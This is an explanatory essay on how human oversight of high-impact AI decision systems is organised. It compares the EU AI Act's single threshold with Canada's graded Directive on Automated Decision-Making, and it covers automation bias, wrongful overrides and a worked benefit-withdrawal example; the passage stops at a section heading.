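# Human oversight of high-impact AI systems: who reviews, what affected people are told, and how reviewers are trained

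## What human oversight means and what its designer has to decide

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch the system while it is in use and can change or stop what it does before it harms someone. It is most needed where AI helps to decide who gets a benefit, a job, a loan, asylum or bail, and lawmakers in many countries now require a person to supervise such systems. The best-known law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Article 14 requires the provider (the organisation that develops a system) to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with the authority to act. The EU's term is "high-risk" system. The more general term "high-impact system" means an AI system whose outputs can seriously affect a person's rights or access to essential services.

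*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law to give a fuller definition of oversight: a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Because the activity must be deliberate, a clerk who happens to notice an odd letter is not overseeing the system if nobody gave the clerk that job or the power to act on it. Overseers monitor the system and intervene when something goes wrong, and they succeed if harm becomes rarer or less severe. By that measure, a reviewer who adds some mistakes can still do good if those mistakes hurt people less than the ones the reviewer prevents.

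*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets Article 14 as requiring a human who can override the system, not merely one who is present. According to *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, an effective reviewer needs enough control over the system and its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, and intentions that fit the role.

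*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes two cases in which these were missing. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers were formally allowed to change a jobseeker's group, but they had too many clients, too little training and no clear rules for doing so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade it. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and produced debt notices where the two differed. Staff could have stopped a notice, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many employees let notices through without checking them properly.

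### Case review, system-level oversight and compliance oversight

Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight usually needs at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a person checks individual outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an error in a report that an AI tool drafted for one patient. For decisions about benefits or jobs, this amounts to case review, in which a reviewer checks outputs one at a time. In systemic, or system-level, oversight, someone tracks aggregate results over days or weeks and, if accuracy drifts, retrains the system, redesigns it or changes how staff use it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining. One person can fill several of these roles, and a caseworker who keeps seeing the same error can report it to whoever has the power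 to change the system.

The layers of oversight catch different problems. A caseworker who reads a file may find that a claimant's sudden "income" was a loan from a sister. Only someone who compares thousands of outcomes will find that the system errs twice as often with seasonal workers, because each file can look reasonable on its own. Neither reviewer would normally ask whether the city had a legal basis for feeding medical records into the system.

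EDPS emphasises real-time oversight because it is the last chance to intervene before a decision takes effect. Staff who check a sample of decisions afterwards find harm that has already happened, and they may never find the errors outside the sample. This is a good reason not to rely on aggregate monitoring alone, but real-time review does little good if the reviewer cannot recognise the problem in the file. AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025) describes a workshop whose participants examined two real cases, from health care and welfare, and concluded that developers had built both systems on the same biased intuitions the reviewers already held. The reviewers therefore had trouble seeing anything unfair. This is an unmeasured impression from one workshop, but the mechanism is believable, and more case review would not fix it.

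### What the designer chooses

Whoever sets up oversight for a high-impact system has to decide who reviews, what to tell the people affected, and how to train the reviewers. The AI Act leaves most of this open. Langer and colleagues note that it specifies little about technical design and requires the provider to work out which measures are appropriate.

The supervisory body may be a single reviewer or a panel of two or more people who judge the same case or system, separately or after discussion. Some organisations use a two-person check (the four-eyes principle), in which two people must each verify an output before anyone acts on it. The designer also chooses what kind of expertise the reviewers have. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), reviewers are typically either domain experts, who know the field well enough to judge an output (an experienced benefits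 caseworker, say), or oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. With more than one reviewer, responsibility can get lost between them, a risk Gaube and colleagues found when they tried their framework on a hiring system with two designated overseers.

Affected people may be told nothing or a great deal. Notice means telling them that an AI system plays a part in a decision about them. An explanation covers how and why someone reached a particular decision. Contestation covers both a person's challenge to the decision and the process for hearing it. Each depends to some extent on the one before. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), records a Spanish participant in a focus group on police use of AI asking how anyone could complain about a system they did not know existed. Informing people can also help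 the reviewer get the facts. The claimant knows about the sister's loan, and the reviewer may have no other way of learning about it.

According to the EDPS, training should cover how the system works, its limits, examples of its failures, and the steps and tools for correcting it. It should also tell reviewers what they are there to achieve, including which kind of error deserves most attention. Missing a breast cancer, which may kill the patient, is a more serious error than annoying a bank customer by wrongly flagging a payment as fraud.

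### What "impact on fundamental rights" covers

Most proposals tie the strength of oversight to a system's impact on fundamental rights. Assessing that impact means asking which right is at stake, how badly a person could suffer, whether the harm is reversible, and how many people it would affect.

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a non-binding guide to assessing AI's effects on human rights, turns these into variables. Scale is the seriousness of the harm. Scope covers the number of people affected and how long the effects last, with attention to vulnerable groups. Reversibility is how fully people can get back to where they were before. The guide groups these three under "severity" and lists probability, the chance that the harm occurs, separately. It prescribes no formula for combining the variables, so two careful cities could grade the same system differently.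 An organisation may use a numerical score, a risk matrix or plain judgement, and may take into account both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many.

A system that proposes to withdraw benefits most obviously affects the right to social security and social assistance, which Article 34 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. FRA's much longer list for public benefits includes privacy, non-discrimination, the rights of children, older people and people with disabilities, good administration and an effective remedy. The severity of a wrongful withdrawal depends heavily on the household, because back payment can reimburse someone who lived on savings but can't return a flat that someone lost in the meantime.

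People who build and run such systems do not always think first of the most obvious right at stake. FRA interviewed eight providers and deployers in the area of public benefits. Five raised bias and five raised privacy or data protection, but none mentioned the right to social security, although one mentioned loss of income. Eight interviews are too few to generalise from, but an organisation that thinks only about privacy and bias could prepare its reviewers for both and leave them unready for the most obvious error, stopping payments to someone who is entitled to them.

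### Two ways a reviewer fails

A reviewer can accept a wrong output, which the literature usually attributes to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes a definition from psychologists that divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where they follow a recommendation they should have rejected. Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly. To address the bias, it requires providers only to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of it, and Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself instead.

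The effect can be large. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, tested software that warns of prescribing errors. Correct advice from the software cut errors by 58.8%, and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did with no software, so they had been checking less carefully. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a later study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee-ligament tears from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The participants in both experiments were at least working in their own field, medicine.

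The opposite failure is the wrongful override, in which a reviewer replaces or disregards the system's output even though it was correct. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decide on bail with an algorithm's recommendation in front of them. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most made overrides no better than random ones. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, suggests that some judges may do better because they seem to pick out the relevant signals from facts such as homelessness or aggravating circumstances. The evidence for that explanation comes from 62 judges.

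Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews experiments in which people both discounted accurate recommendations and relied on inaccurate ones. A designer can't correct both mistakes just by making reviewers more or less trusting. Telling them to be more sceptical, for example, would probably lead them to catch more errors but also to spoil more good decisions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that organisations often adopt AI to outdo human experts, then appoint those same experts to supervise it. It also notes that operators have caught real errors made by automated systems.

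### An illustrative example: 10,000 benefit withdrawals

An example with invented numbers illustrates how the two failures interact. Suppose a city's AI system proposes 10,000 benefit withdrawals a year, of which 9,500 are right and 500 are wrong. One reviewer checks them all, catches 40% of the wrong ones and overturns 5% of the right ones. The reviewer prevents 200 wrongful withdrawals, misses 300, and overturns 475 correct proposals.

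| | No reviewer | One reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful withdrawals that go through | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongful overrides | 0 | 475 |
| All mistakes | 500 | 775 |

The reviewer adds more mistakes than they remove, though not through carelessness. They are eight times as likely to override a wrong proposal as a right one. But right proposals outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a low rate of wrongful overrides produces many mistakes. With that rate at 5%, the reviewer would have to catch 95% of the wrong proposals to break even on the number of mistakes. With a catch rate of 40%, the rate of wrongful overrides would have to fall to about 2.1%.

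The city would not learn much from the rate of agreement between reviewer and system either. This reviewer approves 9,325 of the 10,000 proposals, or 93%. EDPS mentions an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. A figure like that could come from officers who accept recommendations without checking them or from officers who check carefully and find that the system is usually right.

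But the count gives every mistake equal weight. A wrongful withdrawal may leave a family without rent money, whereas a wrongful override means that the city keeps paying somebody who no longer qualifies. Let *H* be the harm of one wrongful withdrawal and *C* the cost of one wrongful override. The total is 500*H* without a reviewer and 300*H* + 475*C* with one. The reviewer therefore reduces total harm when 200*H* is greater than 475*C*, which means that a wrongful withdrawal is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a wrongful override. A withdrawal easily meets that ratio when a household lives on the benefit, but it might not when the benefit is a small supplement that the city can restore within a week, especially once the reviewer's salary and the delay to every case are included.

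Human overrides can also add mistakes that harm the people oversight should protect. Green reports that in bail decisions, judges in several US jurisdictions have often overridden recommendations to release a defendant. When such an override is wrong, it puts a person in jail who should have been released.

A real city would have the further difficulty of not knowing which 500 proposals were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for many oversight decisions the correct outcome is hard or even impossible to establish. Without it, the city can't calculate either the 40% or the 5%.

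### Four views on what should change with impact

People who agree on all of this still disagree about how a system's impact should shape the three choices. Under the graded view, which Canada's directive on automated decisions follows, each system has an impact level, and higher levels bring more requirements. Under the threshold view, which the EU, the United States and South Korea apply in different forms, systems above a single threshold need oversight measures, which organisations can fit to the system and its use. A more sceptical view, which builds on Green's work, is that an organisation should show that its reviewers improve decisions before relying on them as a safeguard. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) defends an affected-person-first view, which judges oversight by whether the person subject to a decision can understand, question and reshape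 it.

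## The case for raising requirements with each level of impact: Canada's directive

Canadian administrative law gives people more protection when a decision matters more to them. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines procedural fairness as a principle whose requirements rise or fall with the significance of a decision and its effect on rights and interests. An official might owe someone refused a camping permit a sentence of reasons, but owe someone refused entry to the country the evidence, a chance to answer it and a full written decision. The argument for graded safeguards is that the same principle should apply when software is involved, because people have as much to lose from a refusal that a system recommended as from one that an official reached alone.

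Review also requires money and attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a department runs one system that chooses the wording of 50,000 reminder letters a year and another that proposes 10,000 benefit withdrawals. At ten minutes a case, checking everything would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff. Checking only the withdrawals would take about 1,670 hours, or about one full-time employee. If the department could afford only that one person and divided their time evenly among all the cases, each would get 100 seconds, which is probably too little to discover that a claimant's "income" was a loan. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests allowing one to three months to review the system itself before launch.

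Many people accept that oversight should increase with risk. The EDPS (2026) recommends more formal and robust oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and allows lighter approaches elsewhere. But an official who has to be "proportionate" must still work out what that means for a particular system, often while colleagues are waiting to launch it. Fixed tiers set the requirements in advance. In testimony on openparliament.ca, Ashley Casovan, who had worked on Canada's directive, pointed legislators to its Appendix C, which matches four types of impact with different compliance requirements, and stressed that the impact assessment should be standard. Canada uses a questionnaire with points, whereas the Council of Europe's guide prescribes no formula.

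### Which decisions the directive covers

The directive came into effect in 2019 and binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020 and to older systems they have significantly modified. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, because of the agency's own statute. It also excludes national security systems, although the government encourages departments to follow as much of the directive as they safely can for these systems.

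Within those institutions, the directive covers any system that gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation about a client. A department can't avoid it by having the officer make the final decision. The directive also covers software that doesn't use AI, such as software that matches records from several sources for an officer, so a scheme like Australia's Robodebt would probably have needed an assessment. It doesn't cover software that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18.

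A department that cannot meet a requirement can ask a government-wide review board for an exception. The department has to identify the requirement and explain why it can't comply, and two senior officials have to approve the request before it goes to the board.

### How the questionnaire produces an impact level

A department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) when it starts to design a system. It completes the assessment again before launch, to check that the answers fit the system it built, and publishes that version. Afterwards it must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

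Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the department first answers 65 risk questions in six areas. The points for its answers add up to the raw impact score, which can reach 169.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what the department reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, whether the programme serves disadvantaged groups |
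| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, who developed it, who is accountable |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision it makes or supports |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, how long they last, whether they are reversible |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Use of personal information, security classification, steps against bias |

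The department then answers 41 mitigation questions, worth up to 77 points. Four, worth 10 points, concern whom it consulted. The other 37, worth 67 points, concern data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, including whether the system keeps an audit trail, whether clients have a recourse process and whether the department has completed a privacy assessment.

If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Below 80% it deducts nothing. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department needs 62 points to earn the deduction. With *R* for the raw impact score and *M* for the mitigation score:

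- Current score = *R* if *M* is 61 or less
- Current score = 0.85 × *R* if *M* is 62 or more
- Score percentage = current score ÷ 169 × 100

The percentage determines the system's impact level. A score of 0% to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and 76% to 100% is Level IV (very high).

Suppose a system that helps decide disability benefit claims has a raw score of 96 out of 169, or 57%, which is Level III. It stays at Level III with 61 mitigation points, but a 62nd point lowers its current score to 81.6, or about 48%, which is Level II.

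The deduction lowers a system's level only if its raw score is near the bottom of a band. If percentages round to the nearest whole number, the deduction moves raw scores of 86 to 100 from Level III to Level II, and raw scores of 128 to 150 from Level IV to Level III. A system with a raw score above 150 stays at Level IV however good its mitigation answers are.

Meeting the directive's requirements does not lower a system's impact level any further. Training staff and getting the expert review reduce the risk, but the system keeps its level until the department completes a new assessment with updated information.

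### What each level requires

The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The table below gives the requirements proposed in its consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The adopted text is not identical to that draft. For example, current guidance places the duty to consult lawyers in subsection 6.3.12, while the draft had it in 6.3.10. A department should therefore check the adopted Appendix C before relying on a particular cell. Current guidance does confirm the numbers of outside experts.

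| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside expert review before launch | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | Plain-language notice in every service channel in use | As Level I | As Level I, and the notice directs people to the published explanation | As Level III |
| Explanation | Published explanation of how the system works in general | As Level I, plus an individual explanation with any refusal of a benefit or service, or any regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
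| Human final decision | Not required; staff take part in quality assurance and can override | As Level I | Required; staff review outputs for accuracy and appropriateness and can override | As Level III |
| Staff training | Training for each role on using and explaining the system, at a high level | As Level I | Training for each role that includes technical aspects and recurs | As Level III |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

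Here, the assistant deputy minister is a senior official who runs the programme that uses the system. The deputy head is the department's most senior official. The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers, so a Level IV system needs approval from elected politicians.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists testing and monitoring outcomes, consulting lawyers before development, and telling people how they can challenge a decision as duties that apply equally at every level. But whether someone gets an individual explanation depends on both the level and the result. Under the directive, claimants assessed by a Level II system get one only if they are refused. This partly makes up for a weakness of grading whole systems, since the same system can do much more harm to one household than to another.

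According to the Government of Canada's peer-review guide, the experts in the first row examine the system and its documents before launch, including the data, bias tests, staff training plans and the department's answers to the AIA. They do not decide anyone's claim. They start with the AIA answers because a wrong answer could put the system at the wrong level. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with it. At Levels II and III they produce a single report, even when several experts take part. At Level IV the department needs at least two independent reports.

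These experts, who may work elsewhere in government, have influence but no veto. Their findings go to the assistant deputy minister with a response from the department, which can decline a recommendation and say why. The department then publishes the review or a plain-language summary before the system launches.

Officials then decide cases for as long as the system is in use. At Levels III and IV, one official must make each final decision. Appendix C does not require a panel or a two-person check on individual cases, even at Level IV. Canada's scheme therefore doubles the minimum number of experts who look at the system but still requires only one person to look at a claimant's file.

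The 15% deduction can determine whether the disability-benefit system has to meet the requirements for Level III or Level II. At Level III, an official would have to make the final decision on every claim. At Level II, the system could refuse a claim by itself, and staff could override the refusal but would have no general duty to review each one. Staff would also no longer need recurring training on technical aspects, an assistant deputy minister could approve the system instead of the deputy head, and the notice would not have to direct claimants to the published explanation. One outside expert would still review the system, and refused claimants would still get an individual explanation and information about recourse.

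Rewarding mitigation makes sense because a department that gets lighter requirements for better data and a working recourse process has a reason to put both in place early. But the safeguards it adds do not always replace the ones it drops. A privacy assessment will not reveal that a claimant's medical form went missing, whereas an official who reads the file might notice. A good recourse process could correct the error later, if the claimant uses it and can manage without the money until then.

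### What changed in 2025

The official account of the June 2025 amendments lists greater transparency about systems and their impacts, stronger accountability of senior officials, better testing and monitoring, and more consistency with other policies. The government also revised the questionnaire, which now has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions, up from 51 and 34. The consultation papers give more detail on what the government proposed and why.

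Under the 2023 text, departments did not have to give notice of a Level I system. One of the Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, from the older questionnaire, covers a system that can categorise and triage data. It had a raw score of 30 and was at Level I, so it needed no notice, expert review or direct human involvement in decisions. The department had to publish an explanation of common results, but clients would not have thought to look for it unless they had learned of the system some other way. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed notice for every system, to strengthen transparency and accountability.

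The same review proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve Level I and II systems, for which the 2023 text had required no approval. It also removed an option in the expert review that let departments publish a system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. The Secretariat thought a journal was unlikely to examine technical and ethical questions as broadly as the directive intended.

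The proposal mostly clarified the existing rule on human involvement. The 2023 text allowed Level I and II systems to make decisions without direct human involvement. The proposal kept that permission and added that people take part in quality assurance and can override the system. This made some system-level oversight explicit at the levels where case review is optional.

Training changed most. The 2023 text had a different rule for each level:

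| | 2023 text | November 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Level I | None | Training for each role, at a high level |
| Level II | Documentation on the system | Training for each role, at a high level |
| Level III | Documentation and completed courses | Training that includes technical aspects and recurs |
| Level IV | Documentation, recurring courses and a means of verifying completion | Training that includes technical aspects and recurs |

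The draft benefits staff at the lower levels, since a manual is a poor substitute for training. But it drops the Level IV requirement to verify that staff have completed their courses. This is an odd requirement to remove at the level where mistakes matter most, although verifying completion would not have shown whether staff had become better at finding errors.

Outside Appendix C, the draft required departments to record complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and to use these records to find and correct problems. If officers keep overriding refusals of seasonal workers, somebody can look into why, though the records alone would not show which overrides were right. The draft also removed the requirement to release custom source code that the government owns because, the Secretariat said, no other government code was still subject to such a rule.

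Overall, the draft raised the minimum requirements and left fewer increases above them. In the table, Levels III and IV differ only in the number of experts and who approves the system, both of which concern the launch. Officials who use the system to decide claims have the same duties at either level, and claimants are told the same things.

The cost argument partly supports this flattening. Once a department has written a plain notice, giving it to another thousand people costs very little, so there is little reason to save it for serious decisions. A human decision costs roughly the same each time, so it makes more sense to grade requirements by impact level for case review than for notice. The draft's sharpest step is in case review, between Levels II and III.

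### Does the score follow the stakes?

The argument from procedural fairness works only if the level reflects what people stand to lose. The Decision and Impact areas, which deal with this most directly, account for 60 of the 169 points. A system with the maximum in both areas and no points elsewhere would score 36% and be placed at Level II, which does not require a human to make the final decision. A system with no points in those two areas would score 64% and be placed at Level III if it had the maximum in the other four.

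No real system would look quite like either, and the remaining 109 points also bear partly on rights. Personal information affects privacy, and the Project area includes whether the programme serves people who already face disadvantage. An algorithm whose outputs cannot be explained is also harder to challenge. Still, the calculation shows that a grave and irreversible decision does not guarantee a high level. A system with all 60 points for Decision and Impact needs about 26 more to reach Level III, and it may not get them if it uses little data and a simple algorithm.

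This makes the score reflect how risky the automation is more than how much the decision matters. That has some merit, because a simple and transparent system may go wrong less often. But a person who loses a disability benefit loses the same amount whether a simple rule or a neural network caused the error, and the fairness principle ties protection to that loss. The 2023 text described the four levels purely by the size, duration and reversibility of a decision's impact. The November 2024 draft added the system's context and the risk of its data, to reflect the questionnaire more accurately. The government thus proposed to change the definitions to match the score, when it could instead have given the impact questions more weight.

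The weights are a matter of judgement. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the Secretariat sets the points for a question by deciding how significant it is relative to the others. A shared formula has an advantage over case-by-case grading because it stops each department from choosing weights that suit its own project. But if the Secretariat has undervalued a risk, every department will undervalue it too.

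The instructions for unknown answers are harder to defend. A department that does not know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for mitigation questions, since a department should not get credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on risk questions, a department that has not found out how reversible a decision is gets fewer points than one that has found out it is irreversible. At Level II and above, an outside expert should catch such gaps when checking the answers. A system rated Level I because of them gets no expert review, so the assistant deputy minister, the Secretariat or a member of the public who reads the published assessment would have to find the error.

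## The case for one threshold and tailored measures: the EU, the United States and South Korea

A Canadian department has to work out which of four levels its system belongs to, while the EU's AI Act uses a single threshold to decide whether human oversight is compulsory. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, but the act bans the uses at the top and requires human oversight only for the high-risk level below them. That level includes software that sorts CVs, scores exams, rates credit or helps decide who gets a public service. The United States government and South Korea also use a single threshold, and both call the systems above it "high-impact".

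Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) notes that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. If it did, an organisation could escape the duty to provide effective oversight by having somebody click "approve".

### Why fixed tiers may not fit

The best argument for a single threshold is that high-impact systems differ in ways that a scale of severity doesn't capture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exam board's system marks 30,000 scripts in one week. If a fixed tier required a person to decide every mark, at ten minutes a script, the board would need 5,000 hours of work that week, or 125 full-time examiners. Checking only the 1,500 scripts closest to the pass mark, where a small marking error matters most, would take 250 hours, or about six examiners. A benefits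 office with 10,000 proposed withdrawals spread over a year could read every file at the same pace with about one employee. A system that matches faces at a railway station needs someone on duty while it runs, because a person wrongly matched may be held overnight before a later review could correct the error.

All three systems could have the same impact level. A legislature that wanted to specify the right arrangement for each in law would have to foresee them all and amend the law whenever the technology changed. It is easier to require effective oversight and let the people who know the system and the workplace decide how to provide it. Canada's own draft gives this approach some support, since it assigned officials at Levels III and IV the same duties in individual cases.

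A single threshold also makes classification errors more serious. A Canadian department that rates its system one level too low loses some safeguards, but an EU system wrongly placed below the threshold has none of the high-risk oversight duties. Oversight therefore depends heavily on how organisations classify their own systems.

### What Article 14 requires of the provider

Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, mainly covers how the provider designs the system, including its interface. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

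The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider builds some of them into the system where this is technically feasible, such as a screen that shows a caseworker which records led to a proposal. It identifies others for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of files that involve children. The provider can use either kind or both.

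The system must reach the deployer in a form that enables reviewers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar.

Article 14 does not require reviewers to use these abilities in every case. At Canada's Level III, an official must make each final decision. An EU deployer could arguably meet Article 14 by having staff check a sample of cases, if the risks and context justified it, although data-protection law separately limits decisions made without human involvement.

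In a way, the word "commensurate" grades oversight by impact. If both are above the threshold, a system that recommends stopping someone's rent money should get stronger measures than one that ranks applicants for a popular evening course. But the act does not define the grades. The provider makes the first judgement, and it may know little about where its product will be used. For example, a company that sells a benefits tool to forty cities can describe a sensible review procedure without knowing that one city has three caseworkers and a backlog.

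### The two-person check and its exception

Article 14 fixes the number of reviewers for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Under that wording, the second reviewer must check the match independently and cannot simply approve the first reviewer's conclusion.

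The exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law treats the two-person check as disproportionate. This weakens the rule where a false match could lead to arrest, detention or removal from the country. A police force might need only one person to act on a face match, while a venue would still need two, if it could lawfully use the system at all.

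Officers following a suspect through a station may have seconds to act, and a busy border post may not have two trained people on every shift. These are reasons for an exception, but its wording isn't limited to emergencies or short-staffed posts. A legislature could apply it to a match an officer examines at a desk three weeks after the event, when finding a second person would be easy.

Police use has other safeguards. The European Commission's text of Article 26 covers searches of recorded material for a particular suspect or convicted person. Police must ask for authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to review by a court. They do not need authorisation when they are first identifying a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts linked to the offence. They may not take a decision that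 harms someone legally on the basis of the system's output alone. These rules bring in a second person, but the judge or authority considers whether the police may search and is not asked to compare the two faces.

### What the deployer has to do

Article 26(2) requires deployers to ensure that reviewers have the necessary support, as well as competence, training and authority. These conditions address real failures, such as the overloaded advisers in Poland and the volume targets in Robodebt. A deployer that overloaded its reviewers or set them volume targets would have trouble showing that it gave them the necessary support.

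It would be harder to say what would have been enough, because Article 26 sets no hours of training, no test and no maximum caseload, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's measures. An office that trains caseworkers for three days on files the system got wrong and an office that shows them a 40-minute video could both record that they had provided training.

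The deployer also has duties that amount to system-level oversight. It must monitor the system, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months in most cases, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. It must then tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the act.

If a system on the act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III) makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that they are subject to it. Different rules apply to law enforcement. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. The general notice duty in Article 26 doesn't specify when people must be told or how much, so a sentence in an application form might be enough. Other provisions of EU law cover explanations and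 the right to human intervention.

### The rights assessment

Some deployers must also assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's text of Article 27 applies this duty to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. It exempts systems for critical infrastructure. A private company that screens job applicants does not have to do this assessment unless it provides a public service, even though its system is high-risk and may deprive someone of a career.

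The assessment describes how, how long and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them. It must also describe the human oversight measures and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority and updates the assessment when it goes out of date. In similar cases, the deployer can rely on an earlier assessment or one the provider has already made.

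Article 27 doesn't tie the strength of oversight to impact, though this looks like the place to do so. It requires a city to describe both the harm its tool might cause and its oversight measures, but the city could report that the tool might wrongly cut off thousands of families and that one reviewer will work from the provider's instructions. The article does not provide for the authority to approve the plan before launch, or for an outside expert to check the answers, as Canada requires from Level II upwards. If the authority thought one reviewer too few, it would have to argue that the measures weren't commensurate, without an official table to cite.

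### Who decides what is enough?

The main objection to tailored measures is therefore that the organisation judges its own needs and has an interest in underestimating them, because more reviewers cost money and slow decisions down. For most of the uses on the list, the provider also assesses whether its own product conforms with the act, without an outside body.

Self-assessment would be less of a worry if the result were easy to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works, and warns that context-dependence and the lack of standards make compliance hard to test. A checklist and an experiment can give opposite results. An inspector might complete the checklist at a benefits office after finding an override button, a training record and a named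 reviewer. If the inspector then put 50 wrong proposals among the month's files, the reviewer might miss 30 of them, a failure the checklist would not have revealed.

Defenders of the single threshold can reply that standards and guidance will supply the detail without fixing it in law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission has asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards on subjects that include human oversight. Once the Commission has accepted such a standard and published a reference to it, providers that follow it have a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities start by assuming they meet the matching legal requirement.

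The European oversight standard is still a draft. DIN, Germany's standards body, published the text on 7 August 2026 as Part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention when an alert goes off, and continuous monitoring. These categories fit the exam board, the benefits office and the station better than four levels of severity would. DIN's list of contents also has headings on reaction time, overloaded reviewers and cases where nobody could intervene in real time.

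One heading is "Testing for automation bias". Article 14 requires only that reviewers be able to remain aware of the bias, so a standard that made providers test for it would be much more useful. The draft also has separate headings on the independence and competence of people who verify biometric matches. But according to DIN, it addresses mainly providers and no particular sector, so it is unlikely to settle how many benefit files one caseworker can properly read in a day, which may matter more to a claimant than anything the caseworker sees on the screen.

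Official guidance on oversight is no further along. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, and guidance on how to comply is to follow. That draft came more than three months after its deadline of 2 February. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, had already published its own *Human oversight guideline* in December 2025, which explains Article 14 paragraph by paragraph for organisations to use until the harmonised standards arrive.

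### What the 2026 Digital Omnibus changed

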